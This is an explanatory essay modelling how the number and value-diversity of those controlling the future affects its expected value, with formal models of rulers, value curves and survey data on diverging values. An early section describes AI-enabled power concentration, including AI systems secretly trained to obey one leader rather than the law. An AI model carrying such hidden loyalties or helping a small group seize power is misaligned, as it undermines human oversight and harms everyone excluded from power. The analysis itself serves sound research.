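# How the number and diversity of power holders affects the expected value of the future

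## What is being compared and how value is measured

Most research on the long-term future is about whether humanity will survive, but some newer research is about who will decide what happens if it does. The number of people who hold power, and how much their values differ, could affect how good the future is. Advanced AI has made this question urgent, because whoever controls the most capable systems may be able to decide how humanity uses resources far beyond Earth.

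The comparison is of how much of the future's possible value is achieved depending on who controls its resources: a single ruler, a clique of a dozen, the government of one nation, a coalition of states, or some arrangement that gives everyone alive a share. The available galaxies and technology are the same in each case, and only the values that guide their use change.

Here, a power holder is a person or group whose values have real influence over how the long-term future's resources are used. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts its definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. By this definition, an unelected official who can block a policy has power, but a voter in a rigged election has none, even with a legal right to vote.

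### Number, diversity and independent authorities

How many people hold power, how different their values are, and how many independent armed authorities exist are three separate questions, though people often treat them as one when arguing about concentrated power.

A thousand officials who rose through the same party far outnumber ten strangers from random places around the world. But if the officials think alike on everything that bears on distant galaxies, they have only one outlook between them. If one person in a thousand has some valuable moral outlook, ten strangers have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a thousand strangers have about a 63% chance. A thousand officials who share a single outlook have a 0.1% chance, the same as a lone ruler.

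*The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes in counting power holders that any two of them differ as much as two randomly chosen living people. The essay acknowledges that this assumption fits badly when a few people seize power together, since such groups are usually close-knit and come from similar backgrounds. Any claim that a particular number of power holders is "enough" depends on that assumption.

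The number of armed authorities is also separate from how widely power is spread. A world state with universal suffrage could give a real say to billions of people who disagree about nearly everything, yet have one army and one final procedure for making decisions. Fifty rival dictatorships would spread power among far fewer people, but only they could fight a war between states. Researchers call the world state a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, whether that body represents one person or everyone. An argument against rival armies or arms races is therefore not an argument for dictatorship or against universal suffrage.

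### How AI could concentrate power

Power today is uneven but fairly spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Much of this spread exists because large undertakings need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. AI that did the work of employees, civil servants and soldiers would remove the need to persuade them, and would shift income from workers to the owners of the AI. Such systems could also obey one leader instead of the law, either openly or because someone had secretly trained them to be loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, list both open and secret loyalty as dangers, alongside exclusive access to the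 most capable AI.

A lead in AI research could supply that exclusive access. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top companies have stayed within a few months of one another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability, perhaps so large that police forces and armies would have to rely on one company's system to protect them from that same system. Stead and Hobbs report that control of the hardware is already concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlling over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

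Earlier tyrannies ended, but this kind might not. Dictators have depended on generals and officials who could turn on them and on populations whose labour they needed, and they eventually died. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they could not run without human participation. Stead and Hobbs add that a self-reinforcing lead in AI could shut out foreign challengers, and that values built into AI systems could outlast the person who chose them. The result would be lock-in, where present decisions fix values or institutions for a very long time. Without lock-in, the number of power holders at any one time would matter much less, because later generations could redistribute power.

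80,000 Hours acknowledges that the research feedback loop might fizzle out and let laggards catch up, or that commercial competition might keep strong models in many hands. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. That estimate combines gut judgments with a simple model that also relies on gut judgments, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The breakdown is more informative. Most of the risk comes from routes involving a head of government, while routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government first.

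### A scale for the value of futures

Comparing the arrangements requires a scale. Fix some moral view, set extinction at 0, and set the best feasible future at 1. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), take "best feasible" to mean the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so roughly the luckiest future in ten thousand. Every other future gets its number from a comparison with a gamble. Take a future F, and find the probability p at which the moral view ranks a guarantee of F exactly level with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Then

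v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

and p is the share of value that F achieves. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. A near-best future is one that achieves most of the value within reach; Moorhouse and MacAskill set the bar for it at 0.9, and call a future that passes 0.5 "mostly great". Futures with enough suffering in them fall below zero.

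The expected value of an arrangement is the average of these shares, each weighted by its probability. If one-man rule had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a future worth 0.9 and otherwise led to a worthless one, its expected value would be 0.09.

The scale works only for moral views that can consistently rank any two prospects, and some respectable views hold that certain outcomes are not comparable. It does not require objective moral truth. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, notes that people who reject objective moral truth can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

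What a smaller share of resources costs depends on the shape of a person's values. On linear values, twice the resources, well used, are worth twice as much, without limit. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs, has values like this. On easily satisfied values, extra resources soon add little, as with someone who wants the Milky Way full of thriving human societies and hardly minds what happens elsewhere. About 20 billion galaxies lie within humanity's potential reach. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an easily satisfied view assigns n well-used galaxies a value of n/(n + 1). One galaxy then gives half of everything, and 99 galaxies give 0.99. A person with that view who received 1% of the galaxies, 200 million of them, would lose next to nothing. On a linear view the same 1% is worth 0.01, and a perfect Milky Way with nothing good beyond it is worth one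 20-billionth. (Shares need not be exclusive, either: two value systems are resource-compatible when the same resources can satisfy most of what both want.)

### Why near-best futures may be a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that near-best futures are a narrow target. If almost any prosperous and peaceful future came close to 1, it would hardly matter for value who was in charge, so long as they kept the peace. Their test case is "common-sense utopia", a world with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, on an Earth whose wild places have recovered. They grant that this would be wonderful in absolute terms, but it could still fall far short of what was possible because of errors that its inhabitants might never notice.

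Society could err in either direction in how it treats digital minds. If people own such minds as they own software today, vast numbers of beings might live much worse lives than they could have. If the minds get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon outvote everyone else, which on some moral views would lose whatever is distinctively worthwhile about human values. Moral views also disagree about population size. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a small population of very happy people loses nearly all the value the future could have had, but other views favour such a population.

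To show how such errors combine, Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of a future as a product of factors, each scored from 0 to 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N.

If value is the product of five factors and each is half right, the total is 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3% of the maximum. If each is 80% right, the total is about a third of the maximum. A single very low score can also make the total tiny, even when the others are high. The scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

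The expected value is just as low if, instead of setting every factor to one half, we draw each of the N factors independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The expected product is then 2^−N, which for five factors is again 1/32, and three-quarters of these random futures score below about 0.034. Strictly, the share of value should be measured against the best feasible future rather than perfection, which raises the figure slightly. With five factors, the best future in ten thousand scores about 0.64, so the average future achieves about 5% of the best feasible value. Only about one future in 160 achieves half of it.

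This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the factors multiply. If they added up, a future that was half right on everything would be worth half the maximum, and the thesis would lose this support. Multiplication seems right for some pairs. For example, a civilisation of happy and free clones looks badly flawed to anyone who values variety, and it isn't obvious that any amount of extra happiness would make up for that. The second assumption is that the factors are independent. If a single cause, such as the quality of a civilisation's moral reflection, moved all five up and down together, the expected product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, more than five times higher but still low. The distribution of power bears most directly on the independence assumption, because a single ruler's judgement, good or bad, would affect all the factors at once.

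Linear values also make the target narrow because a near-best future then has to use almost all the available resources, and in very nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than almost all the others, by analogy with wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, where a few cases are far larger than the rest. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what future minds of unknown design could experience, but the analogy at least makes a steep distribution of value plausible.

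Moorhouse and MacAskill challenge the idea that a mostly great future is easy to reach if value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole, the view behaves in practice like a linear one, because humanity can shift the total value of so large a universe only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and goods and bads are counted separately, each with its own curve, then even a tiny proportion of bad matters a great deal. In a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, putting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use could mean a whole star system of misery, and on a natural version of the view that is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. A view that subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling avoids this problem, but it has the strange implication that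 a future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly offset by goods elsewhere, plus one happy star system, would count as mostly great.

These arguments help show which moral theories are plausible, but they are much less informative about what people want. Most people today care little about very distant galaxies, as a footnote in Forethought's essay on moral diversity points out, and people can hold easily satisfied values without a systematic theory to justify them.

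The thesis applies only to futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated attempt to bring about the best outcome, whatever that may be. If that outcome is a narrow target, humanity is unlikely to hit it by accident. Somebody with power has to aim at it, and the division of power determines whether anyone who would aim at it has a say.

### Fairness and legitimacy

Suppose a usurper takes control of the world and uses the galaxies exactly as a free and well-informed humanity would have used them. If the moral view behind the scale counts only how resources are ultimately used, the two futures get the same score. Many people would still say that the usurper wronged billions of others by denying them a say. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future intrinsically requires a just or legitimate process. Forethought's essay on moral diversity sets aside the unfairness of extreme concentration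 and the illegitimacy of coups, but notes that both would probably favour spreading power more widely than its models suggest. Someone who believes that everyone has a right to a say can oppose a ruler even while accepting that this ruler would produce a somewhat better future.

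## When the number of rulers makes no difference

In the simplest model of the problem, the expected value of the future is the same for any number of rulers. Good values are more likely to turn up somewhere among a thousand rulers than in a single one, but in this model that does not raise the expected value. Anyone who argues for spreading or concentrating power has to point to something the model leaves out.

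In a simple model, N rulers are drawn at random from a population in which a fraction p has good values, meaning values that would put resources to their best use according to the moral view used to measure the future's value. Each ruler controls 1/N of the galaxies, and the rulers don't trade or fight. Those with good values use their share as it would be used in the best feasible future, which is worth 1, and the others produce nothing of value. As on linear values, the value of the future is proportional to the share of resources controlled by rulers with good values, so a future in which they control a tenth of the galaxies is worth 0.1.

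Each ruler has a probability p of being good and controls 1/N of everything, so each adds p/N to the expected value. With N rulers,

E[V] = N × (p/N) = p.

Extra rulers bring extra chances of finding someone good, but whoever turns up controls proportionally less. Only the spread of possible outcomes changes. A single yes-or-no draw has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent draws has variance

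Var(V) = p(1 − p)/N.

If p = 1%, one ruler gives a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of a worthless one. With 100 rulers, there is a 37% chance that none is good, a 37% chance that exactly one is, and a 26% chance that two or more are. With a million rulers, about 10,000 are good, and their share falls between 0.98% and 1.02% about 95% of the time. The expected value is 0.01 in all three cases, but the standard deviation falls from about 0.1 with one ruler to 0.01 with 100 and 0.0001 with a million.

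The near-certain 1% and the gamble that usually yields nothing are equally good on this scale, because the scale is built from such gambles. Many people would still prefer the safe option. They must either think that value isn't proportional to the share in good hands or have a separate reason to avoid risk, such as doubt about which moral view is right.

The result also holds when shares are unequal, provided that good rulers are no more likely than others to get the large ones. If one ruler holds half the galaxies and a million others split the rest, the expected value is still 0.01, though the variance is as high as it would be with four rulers with equal shares. The result also holds when goodness is a matter of degree. If each ruler achieves some fraction of what their territory could yield, the expected value is the population's average fraction, however many rulers there are.

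### Like-minded rulers

Independent draws are a poor description of a junta or a company's leadership. Let r be the correlation between any two rulers in whether they have good values. If r is 0.1 and p is 1%, learning that one ruler is good raises the chance that another is good from 1% to 10.9%. The expected value stays at p, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the draws are independent. The variance, however, now includes a contribution from every pair of rulers:

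Var(V) = p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r].

As N grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the second approaches r, so adding more rulers of the same kind eventually barely reduces the variance. The group has the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent rulers. With r at 0.1, ten rulers are equivalent to about five independent ones, a hundred to about nine, and a million to just under ten. With r at 0.5, a group of any size is equivalent to at most two. If a thousand officials share a single outlook, r is 1 and the group is equivalent to one ruler.

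Uncertainty about p has the same effect. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, because nobody knows whether careful reflection leads anyone to good values. To someone who doesn't know which, the rulers are correlated, since finding one good ruler would show that p is 2%. Adding rulers averages out the differences between them but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about p, so even with a million rulers the standard deviation is 0.01, a hundred times what the simple formula gives.

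### When value is not proportional to the share in good hands

Now let value be some other function f of the share S in good hands, still with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. With a lone ruler, S is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is still p, whatever the shape of f. With a vast number of independent rulers, S is almost exactly p, so the value is about f(p). Having many rulers is therefore better than having one if f(p) is larger than p, and worse if it is smaller.

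The function f is concave if each extra bit of good control adds less than the last, and convex if each adds more. By Jensen's inequality, E[f(S)] is at most f(E[S]) when f is concave, and at least f(E[S]) when f is convex. Variation in S therefore lowers expected value when f is concave and raises it when f is convex.

The same reasoning applies to intermediate numbers of rulers. If one ruler is removed at random from any group and their resources are divided equally among the rest, the share held by good rulers stays the same on average but varies more. The expected value therefore can't rise if f is concave, and can't fall if f is convex.

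In the concave example, value is the square root of the share of galaxies controlled by rulers with good values, so 1% of the galaxies yields a tenth of all possible value. In the convex example, value is the square of that share, so 1% yields only a ten-thousandth. The last column of the table gives a threshold case, in which the future is worth 1 if rulers with good values control more than half of the galaxies and 0 otherwise. All the figures assume that p is 1% and the rulers are independent.

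| Number of rulers | Proportional | Square root | Square | Threshold at one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.0002 | about 10⁻⁷³ |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | effectively 0 |

In the square-root case, spreading power from one person to a million multiplies expected value by ten, and most of that gain comes from the first hundred rulers. Forethought's essay on moral diversity finds that the gain levels off similarly in a model with trade. Once a group is large enough to include the rare people who matter, adding more people brings the outcome closer to its average but doesn't raise that average.

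Easily satisfied values are extremely concave, so one good ruler among a hundred has enough galaxies to satisfy them almost completely. The expected value is therefore almost exactly the chance that at least one ruler is good. That chance is 1% with one ruler, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a million, so the intuition about a thousand rulers is right for these values.

For the square, the expected value is p² plus the variance, so more variance raises it. A million independent rulers give an expected value of 0.0001, but a million rulers with a correlation of 0.1 give about 0.0011, because they are more likely to be good together.

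In the threshold case, only concentrated control has a realistic chance of reaching the target. With just three rulers, the chance of a good majority is about 1 in 3,400. But this depends on good values being rare. If 60% of people had good values, a lone ruler would succeed 60% of the time, and 101 independent rulers would have a good majority about 98% of the time.

Few moral views are convex, meaning that value grows faster than resources, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* sets such views aside as very implausible. But institutions can create a threshold even for someone with linear values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that under majority rule, most people could ban goods that they care little about but a minority values highly. A minority with 1% of the votes might then get nothing, whereas 1% of the galaxies would have given it 0.01 of the value of having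 them all.

Dividing power by subject also creates convexity. In the model where value is the product of five factors, suppose that a good ruler sets any factor they govern to 1 and a bad ruler sets it to 0. If five rulers each govern all five factors in their own territory, the expected value is p. If each instead governs one factor everywhere, all five must be good for the future to have any value, so the expected value is p⁵, or one in ten billion when p is 1%. In this model, a government of specialised ministries with independently chosen heads would do far worse than a lone ruler or separate territories.

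### A correction on the Effective Altruism Forum

*Convergence and Compromise* lists concentrated power among the obstacles to a mostly great future because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views. When MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarised the essay in a forum post, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a commenter, OscarD, replied that the claim was correct but possibly for the wrong reason. A small group is more likely to have no good members, but it is also more likely to have an unusually high proportion of them. Concentration by itself therefore only increases the variance in how much power good people hold. It lowers expected value if having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. Trade and compromise could make this true. MacAskill answered that this was the argument they had meant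 to make.

Moorhouse also agreed, but added that reasonable views that are concave in goods tend to be more sensitive to bads, and that the expected quantity of bads might also rise with the number of actors.

The effect of adding rulers depends on how harm enters the model. Suppose we extend it so that 1% of people have good values, another 1% have values that lead them to create bads, and the value of the future is the square root of the good share minus the square root of the bad share. The expected value is then 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 with one ruler and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 with a million, so the number of rulers again makes no difference. If bads count double, the expected value is −0.01 with one ruler and −0.1 with a million, so spreading power makes the outcome ten times worse.

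But if harm is proportional to the bad share, expected harm is the same however many rulers there are. A million rulers then score 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, against 0 for one ruler, and they still score higher if harm counts double. Moorhouse's point counts against spreading power only if a small bad share does disproportionate harm.

Some views put a floor under how bad a future can be, and the early harms use up most of the distance to it. Forethought considers any meaningful floor implausible. In a world already near the floor, such a view could recommend adding any amount of misery in exchange for a small quantity of goods. Without a floor, harm could be roughly proportional to the bad share, in which case the number of rulers would not change the expected harm.

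Proportional harm can still be very large. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* considers a future in which 1% of resources goes to carrying out threats. If bads and goods weigh equally, even the worst such threats reduce the future's value by only two percentage points, but if bads weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than extinction. Under the second weighting, a million rulers drawn from a population in which 99% of people are good and 1% are bad would almost certainly produce a slightly bad future, worth about 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. A lone ruler drawn from the same population has a 99% chance of producing an excellent future, worth 1, and a 1% chance of producing one worth −100, so the expected value is also −0.01.

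Moorhouse also suggested that more actors might be better even on linear values, because each would have more partners to trade with, but said he hadn't thought this through.

### Assumptions that keep the balance

Even if value is proportional, the number of rulers can matter when they are not chosen at random. The model selects rulers by lottery, but people who seize power are not a random sample. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that anyone who took over would probably have much worse values than we would have expected before learning of the takeover. If 1% of the public has good values but only 0.2% of would-be usurpers do, sharing power with the public has five times the expected value of one usurper. If a process reliably picked unusually wise rulers, concentrating power would have the higher expected value.

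The model also rules out trade. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values who are competing for power may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. In the neutral model, someone with linear values would be indifferent between a 1% chance of winning all the galaxies and a guaranteed 1% of them. Any gain from compromise must therefore depend on something the model excludes, such as the resources lost in fighting or differences in what the two sides want.

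The model also doesn't allow rulers to pool their resources for something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers people who care somewhat about a moral public good (something many people want to exist for moral reasons) but care more about their own selfish goods. Each person acting alone would spend on the selfish goods. All of them may be better off if they agree to fund the moral public good together, but a lone ruler with the same preferences has nobody to make that agreement with.

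The possibility of conflict between rulers is a reason to prefer concentrated power. If a divided world wasted a fifth of its resources on fighting, guarding borders or racing for territory, its expected value would fall from 0.01 to 0.008. A lone ruler would avoid this loss, having no rivals to fight.

Finally, the model assumes that no single actor can ruin everything. Let each ruler have an independent chance d of being someone who would destroy all value everywhere and is able to. A good ruler's contribution then survives only if none of the other N − 1 rulers is a destroyer, so the expected value becomes

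E[V] = p(1 − d)^(N − 1).

If one person in a million is a destroyer and p is 1%, the expected value is almost unchanged with a hundred rulers, but it falls to about 0.0037 with a million and below 0.000001 with ten million.

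## How much people's values differ and who comes to rule

The neutral model takes p, the fraction of people with good values, as given and assumes that rulers are chosen by lottery. But p depends on how much people's values differ once they have the power to act on them fully. Who rules hardly matters if nearly everyone would want much the same future. If people would want very different futures, p is small by almost anyone's standards, and it matters a great deal whether the rulers resemble everyone else.

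### From ordinary disagreement to catastrophe

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) rests on two premises. The first is that people who agree about how to improve today's world may, with far more power, want futures that would horrify one another. For example, a utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty. With control of everything, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems that know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a radical loss. The second premise is that AI may give some people or groups the power to bring about what they want. The paper concludes that AI could lead to a future that most people would consider a catastrophe, even if the AI obeyed its controllers perfectly.

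The first premise is the more controversial one. AI Impacts notes that people might substantially agree about good outcomes after extensive reflection. Different aims can also be compatible. Katja Grace, the page's lead author, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people may still compete if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

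In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar premise from an argument about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that human value is fragile, so that if an AI's goals leave out a single important element, the future it builds could be worthless. For example, an AI that cared about everything except variety might replay one perfect experience forever. The reasoning is that two goals may favour nearly the same choices among ordinary options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger set, including very strange options. In that larger set, the best option by one goal may be no better than a random option by the other.

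Carlsmith points out that this argument needs a fuller account of when and why the goals diverge. Suppose two people score every possible future, each person's scores follow a bell curve, and the two sets of scores have a 0.9 correlation. If one person picks their favourite out of a million futures, that future will score about 4.9 standard deviations above average for them and 4.4 for the other person. The other person gets 90% of the improvement they would have got by choosing, however many futures there are.

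Suppose instead that each extra standard deviation makes a future ten times as valuable, which is closer to the steep distribution of value that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. Because of the shortfall of half a standard deviation, the other person then typically gets about a third of the value they could have had. If there are a trillion trillion futures to choose from, they typically get about a tenth. Small differences in values therefore cause large losses only if value is distributed steeply or if the correlation breaks down at the extremes.

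Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's reasoning to people, since nothing in it is specific to machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endlessly repeated bliss or life inside an experience machine. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often think in similar ways and even read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might empty it. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of pleasure is best. People also want many things for themselves and their families, so two complete egoists with the same tastes would still want incompatible futures.

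The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track before splitting towards different cities. Passengers who get off before the split can take any of the lines.

Carlsmith doesn't fully endorse this argument. Taken to its limit, it implies that each person should distrust everyone else, and then their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values. He thinks many people, if given total power, would do far better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal. He also notes that societies have never depended on everyone sharing the same ultimate aims. They rely partly on checks and balances, so people don't have to find out what others would do with absolute power. But he says the absence of a dictator isn't enough for a good future, because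 people with good aims also need enough power to protect themselves.

One reader objected that if every additional powerful being with different values made everyone else worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for people already alive, which seems false. People with different aims still produce things that others want. The argument from differing values is therefore strongest when one person has all the power and no longer needs anyone else.

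### Why present agreement may overstate shared values

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that present moral agreement is weak evidence of shared ultimate values. People of nearly every outlook want health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts, but health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what one wants can both support a vaccination programme. But with the technology to perfect a life, the first might create a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires to satisfy, which could be worth little to the second.

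People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which the church had previously endorsed. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A ruler with no rivals and no need for trading partners would face much less pressure to conform.

Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far. If two people start at the same spot and each walk ten metres, they will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture moral reflection as an at least partly random walk through the space of possible views. In a purely random walk, the typical gap between two people grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 14 steps after 100 and 141 after 10,000. But even a slight pull towards a common point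 would limit the gap. If each step also brought both people 1% of the way back to a shared centre, the typical gap would level off at about ten steps.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anything would pull people toward the same values. Objective moral truths might, if they exist, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would find such truths alien. People might avoid learning them, or learn them and not care. If there are no such truths, the pull would have to come from shared human preferences, which seem a poor guide to which of countless possible artificial experiences is most valuable. The assumption that AI advisers would lead different rulers to the same conclusions is open to question.

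### What surveys show

Surveys from recent decades show countries' values diverging on many questions, so the spread of liberal and democratic values over the past two centuries may not be evidence that values tend to converge.

The World Values Survey has polled representative samples of adults in seven waves since 1981. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part at least twice, with 406,185 respondents in total, and 40 questions about values had appeared in every wave. Countries' average answers grew further apart over time on 27 of the 40 questions, with the largest increases on tolerance and obedience. Between the first and last waves, the spread between countries' averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named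 obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%.

Different countries took part in different waves, so a changing mix of countries could have produced this trend. But it also appears among 33 countries with data from all three decades between 1990 and 2019. Their values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no clear change after that.

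Getting richer didn't make countries' values alike either. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. This is some evidence against assuming that abundance would bring people's values together, though advanced AI could create unprecedented wealth.

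The surveys show no general trend in disagreement within countries. *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023) uses related data from 81 countries and finds that polarisation over values in the United States has remained stable. It also finds that values vary about ten times as much within groups based on gender, income or ethnicity as within groups based on the values themselves. The mix of genders, incomes and ethnicities on a ruling council may therefore be a poor guide to how much its members' values differ.

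These surveys ask about present-day life, so they are an uncertain guide to the futures people would choose. Two people who disagree about divorce might both want galaxies full of thriving families, and others who give identical answers might disagree about whether a digital mind can be happy. The surveys are evidence that wealth and contact between cultures don't automatically produce agreement, but they are weaker evidence that people's ideal futures are far apart.

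### Would one person's ideal future be any good?

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, could think much better and no longer had to struggle for power or resources. It is often called CEV, short for coherent extrapolated volition. Habryka (2026) argued in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that a future shaped by Putin's extrapolated volition would probably be much better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values.

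Habryka's claim that Putin's future would be better than an empty universe is much weaker than the claim that it would be close to the best. On the 0-to-1 scale of value, his claim only requires a score above 0. If Putin's future scored 0.05, Habryka would be right, but 95% of the feasible value would still be lost. Habryka would prefer a future based on his own values, and he thinks broad representation is important.

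Habryka argues that autocrats have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty. Much of their cruelty, in his view, comes from the need to pay off cronies and crush rivals, which a completely secure ruler wouldn't have. He also doubts that a ruler's indifference would cause suffering on a vast scale. The ideal cow for producing meat is a mass of muscle and fat cells rather than a conscious animal, and he expects that minds optimised for other purposes would similarly lose the capacity to suffer. A vengeful ruler might torture an enemy forever, but only someone with very unusual convictions would create trillions of copies of that enemy to torture.

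In the comments on Habryka's essay, Thane Ruthenis replied that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, so their ideal world might include victims kept in order to suffer. Ruthenis added that a very selfish ruler might have no interest in a vast civilisation and keep only a small population to terrorise, leaving little flourishing elsewhere to outweigh the terror. Ruthenis thought that Putin gaining control of advanced AI would be worse than extinction in expectation. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children who will have children of their own, and that these descendants would eventually fill the cosmos. He was over 90% confident that Putin's values would not turn out as Ruthenis feared.

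Even with 90% confidence that one person's rule would turn out well, its expected value could be negative. If the good outcome scores 0.05, a 10% chance of an outcome that scores below −0.45 makes one person's rule worse than extinction in expectation. If the good outcome scores 0.5, the bad one must score below −4.5. Whether one person's rule is better than extinction therefore depends partly on how close its good outcomes come to the best possible one.

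Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, worried that a dictator might never reflect, since people dislike changing their minds and a dictator might ignore an AI whose advice contradicted his convictions. Habryka replied that Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, and would have to work at staying the same for centuries. But a ruler could become far better informed without questioning his aims, and might even use AI to keep them from changing.

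A reply posted in May 2026 questioned whether a person has only one extrapolated volition. Hitler might realise that his beliefs about Jews were false if he first gained a perfect understanding of economics and psychology, but if he first gained control over his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before learning anything. The reply put the share of people who value the suffering of others for its own sake, and would still hurt people when completely secure, at between 5% and 50%. It also said that sincere idealists could ruin the future, for example by ending all life in order to end suffering. A commenter later estimated that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and put the risk at about 10% for someone who gained absolute power. All of these figures are guesses. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* names malevolence and ideological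 fanaticism as the values that reflection might fail to correct.

### Who gains power

People who gain concentrated power may differ in their values from the public, which is known as a selection effect.

In Forethought's essay on human takeover, Davidson expects a person who seizes power for themselves and a small group to be unusually self-obsessed and callous. But he thinks whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for the law and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. So a coup would be stronger evidence about its leader's methods than about the future they wanted. Callous people also often mistreat others for their own benefit, and they would have less reason to once they ruled a world of plenty.

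In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They cite research suggesting that people with such traits may be over-represented among business, military and political leaders. Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power, and their traits may help them get it. The most dangerous people may also be the hardest to study, because much research on psychopaths uses prisoners, while a malevolent person with good self-control is likely to stay out of prison and may pose as a selfless visionary.

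Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to worse outcomes is fairly weak. Historians may notice malevolent traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. Political instability or extremist ideology may also explain atrocities better than personality does. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. Some autocracies have also produced relatively benign rulers, such as Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew.

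Habryka accepts that power and malevolence are correlated but thinks people who gain power must be selected mostly for competence. He puts Putin at around the 90th percentile for evil and says people everywhere exaggerate how evil foreign leaders are.

Rulers could be selected mostly for competence and still be much worse than average. Picking one ruler from 134 million people means halving the field 27 times. Suppose 24 of those halvings are unrelated to malevolence, but in each of the other three, every malevolent candidate survives and half of the rest drop out. The odds that the ruler is malevolent then rise eightfold. If 1% of the population is malevolent, the ruler has about a 7.5% chance of being malevolent, even though competence or luck decided 24 of the 27 halvings.

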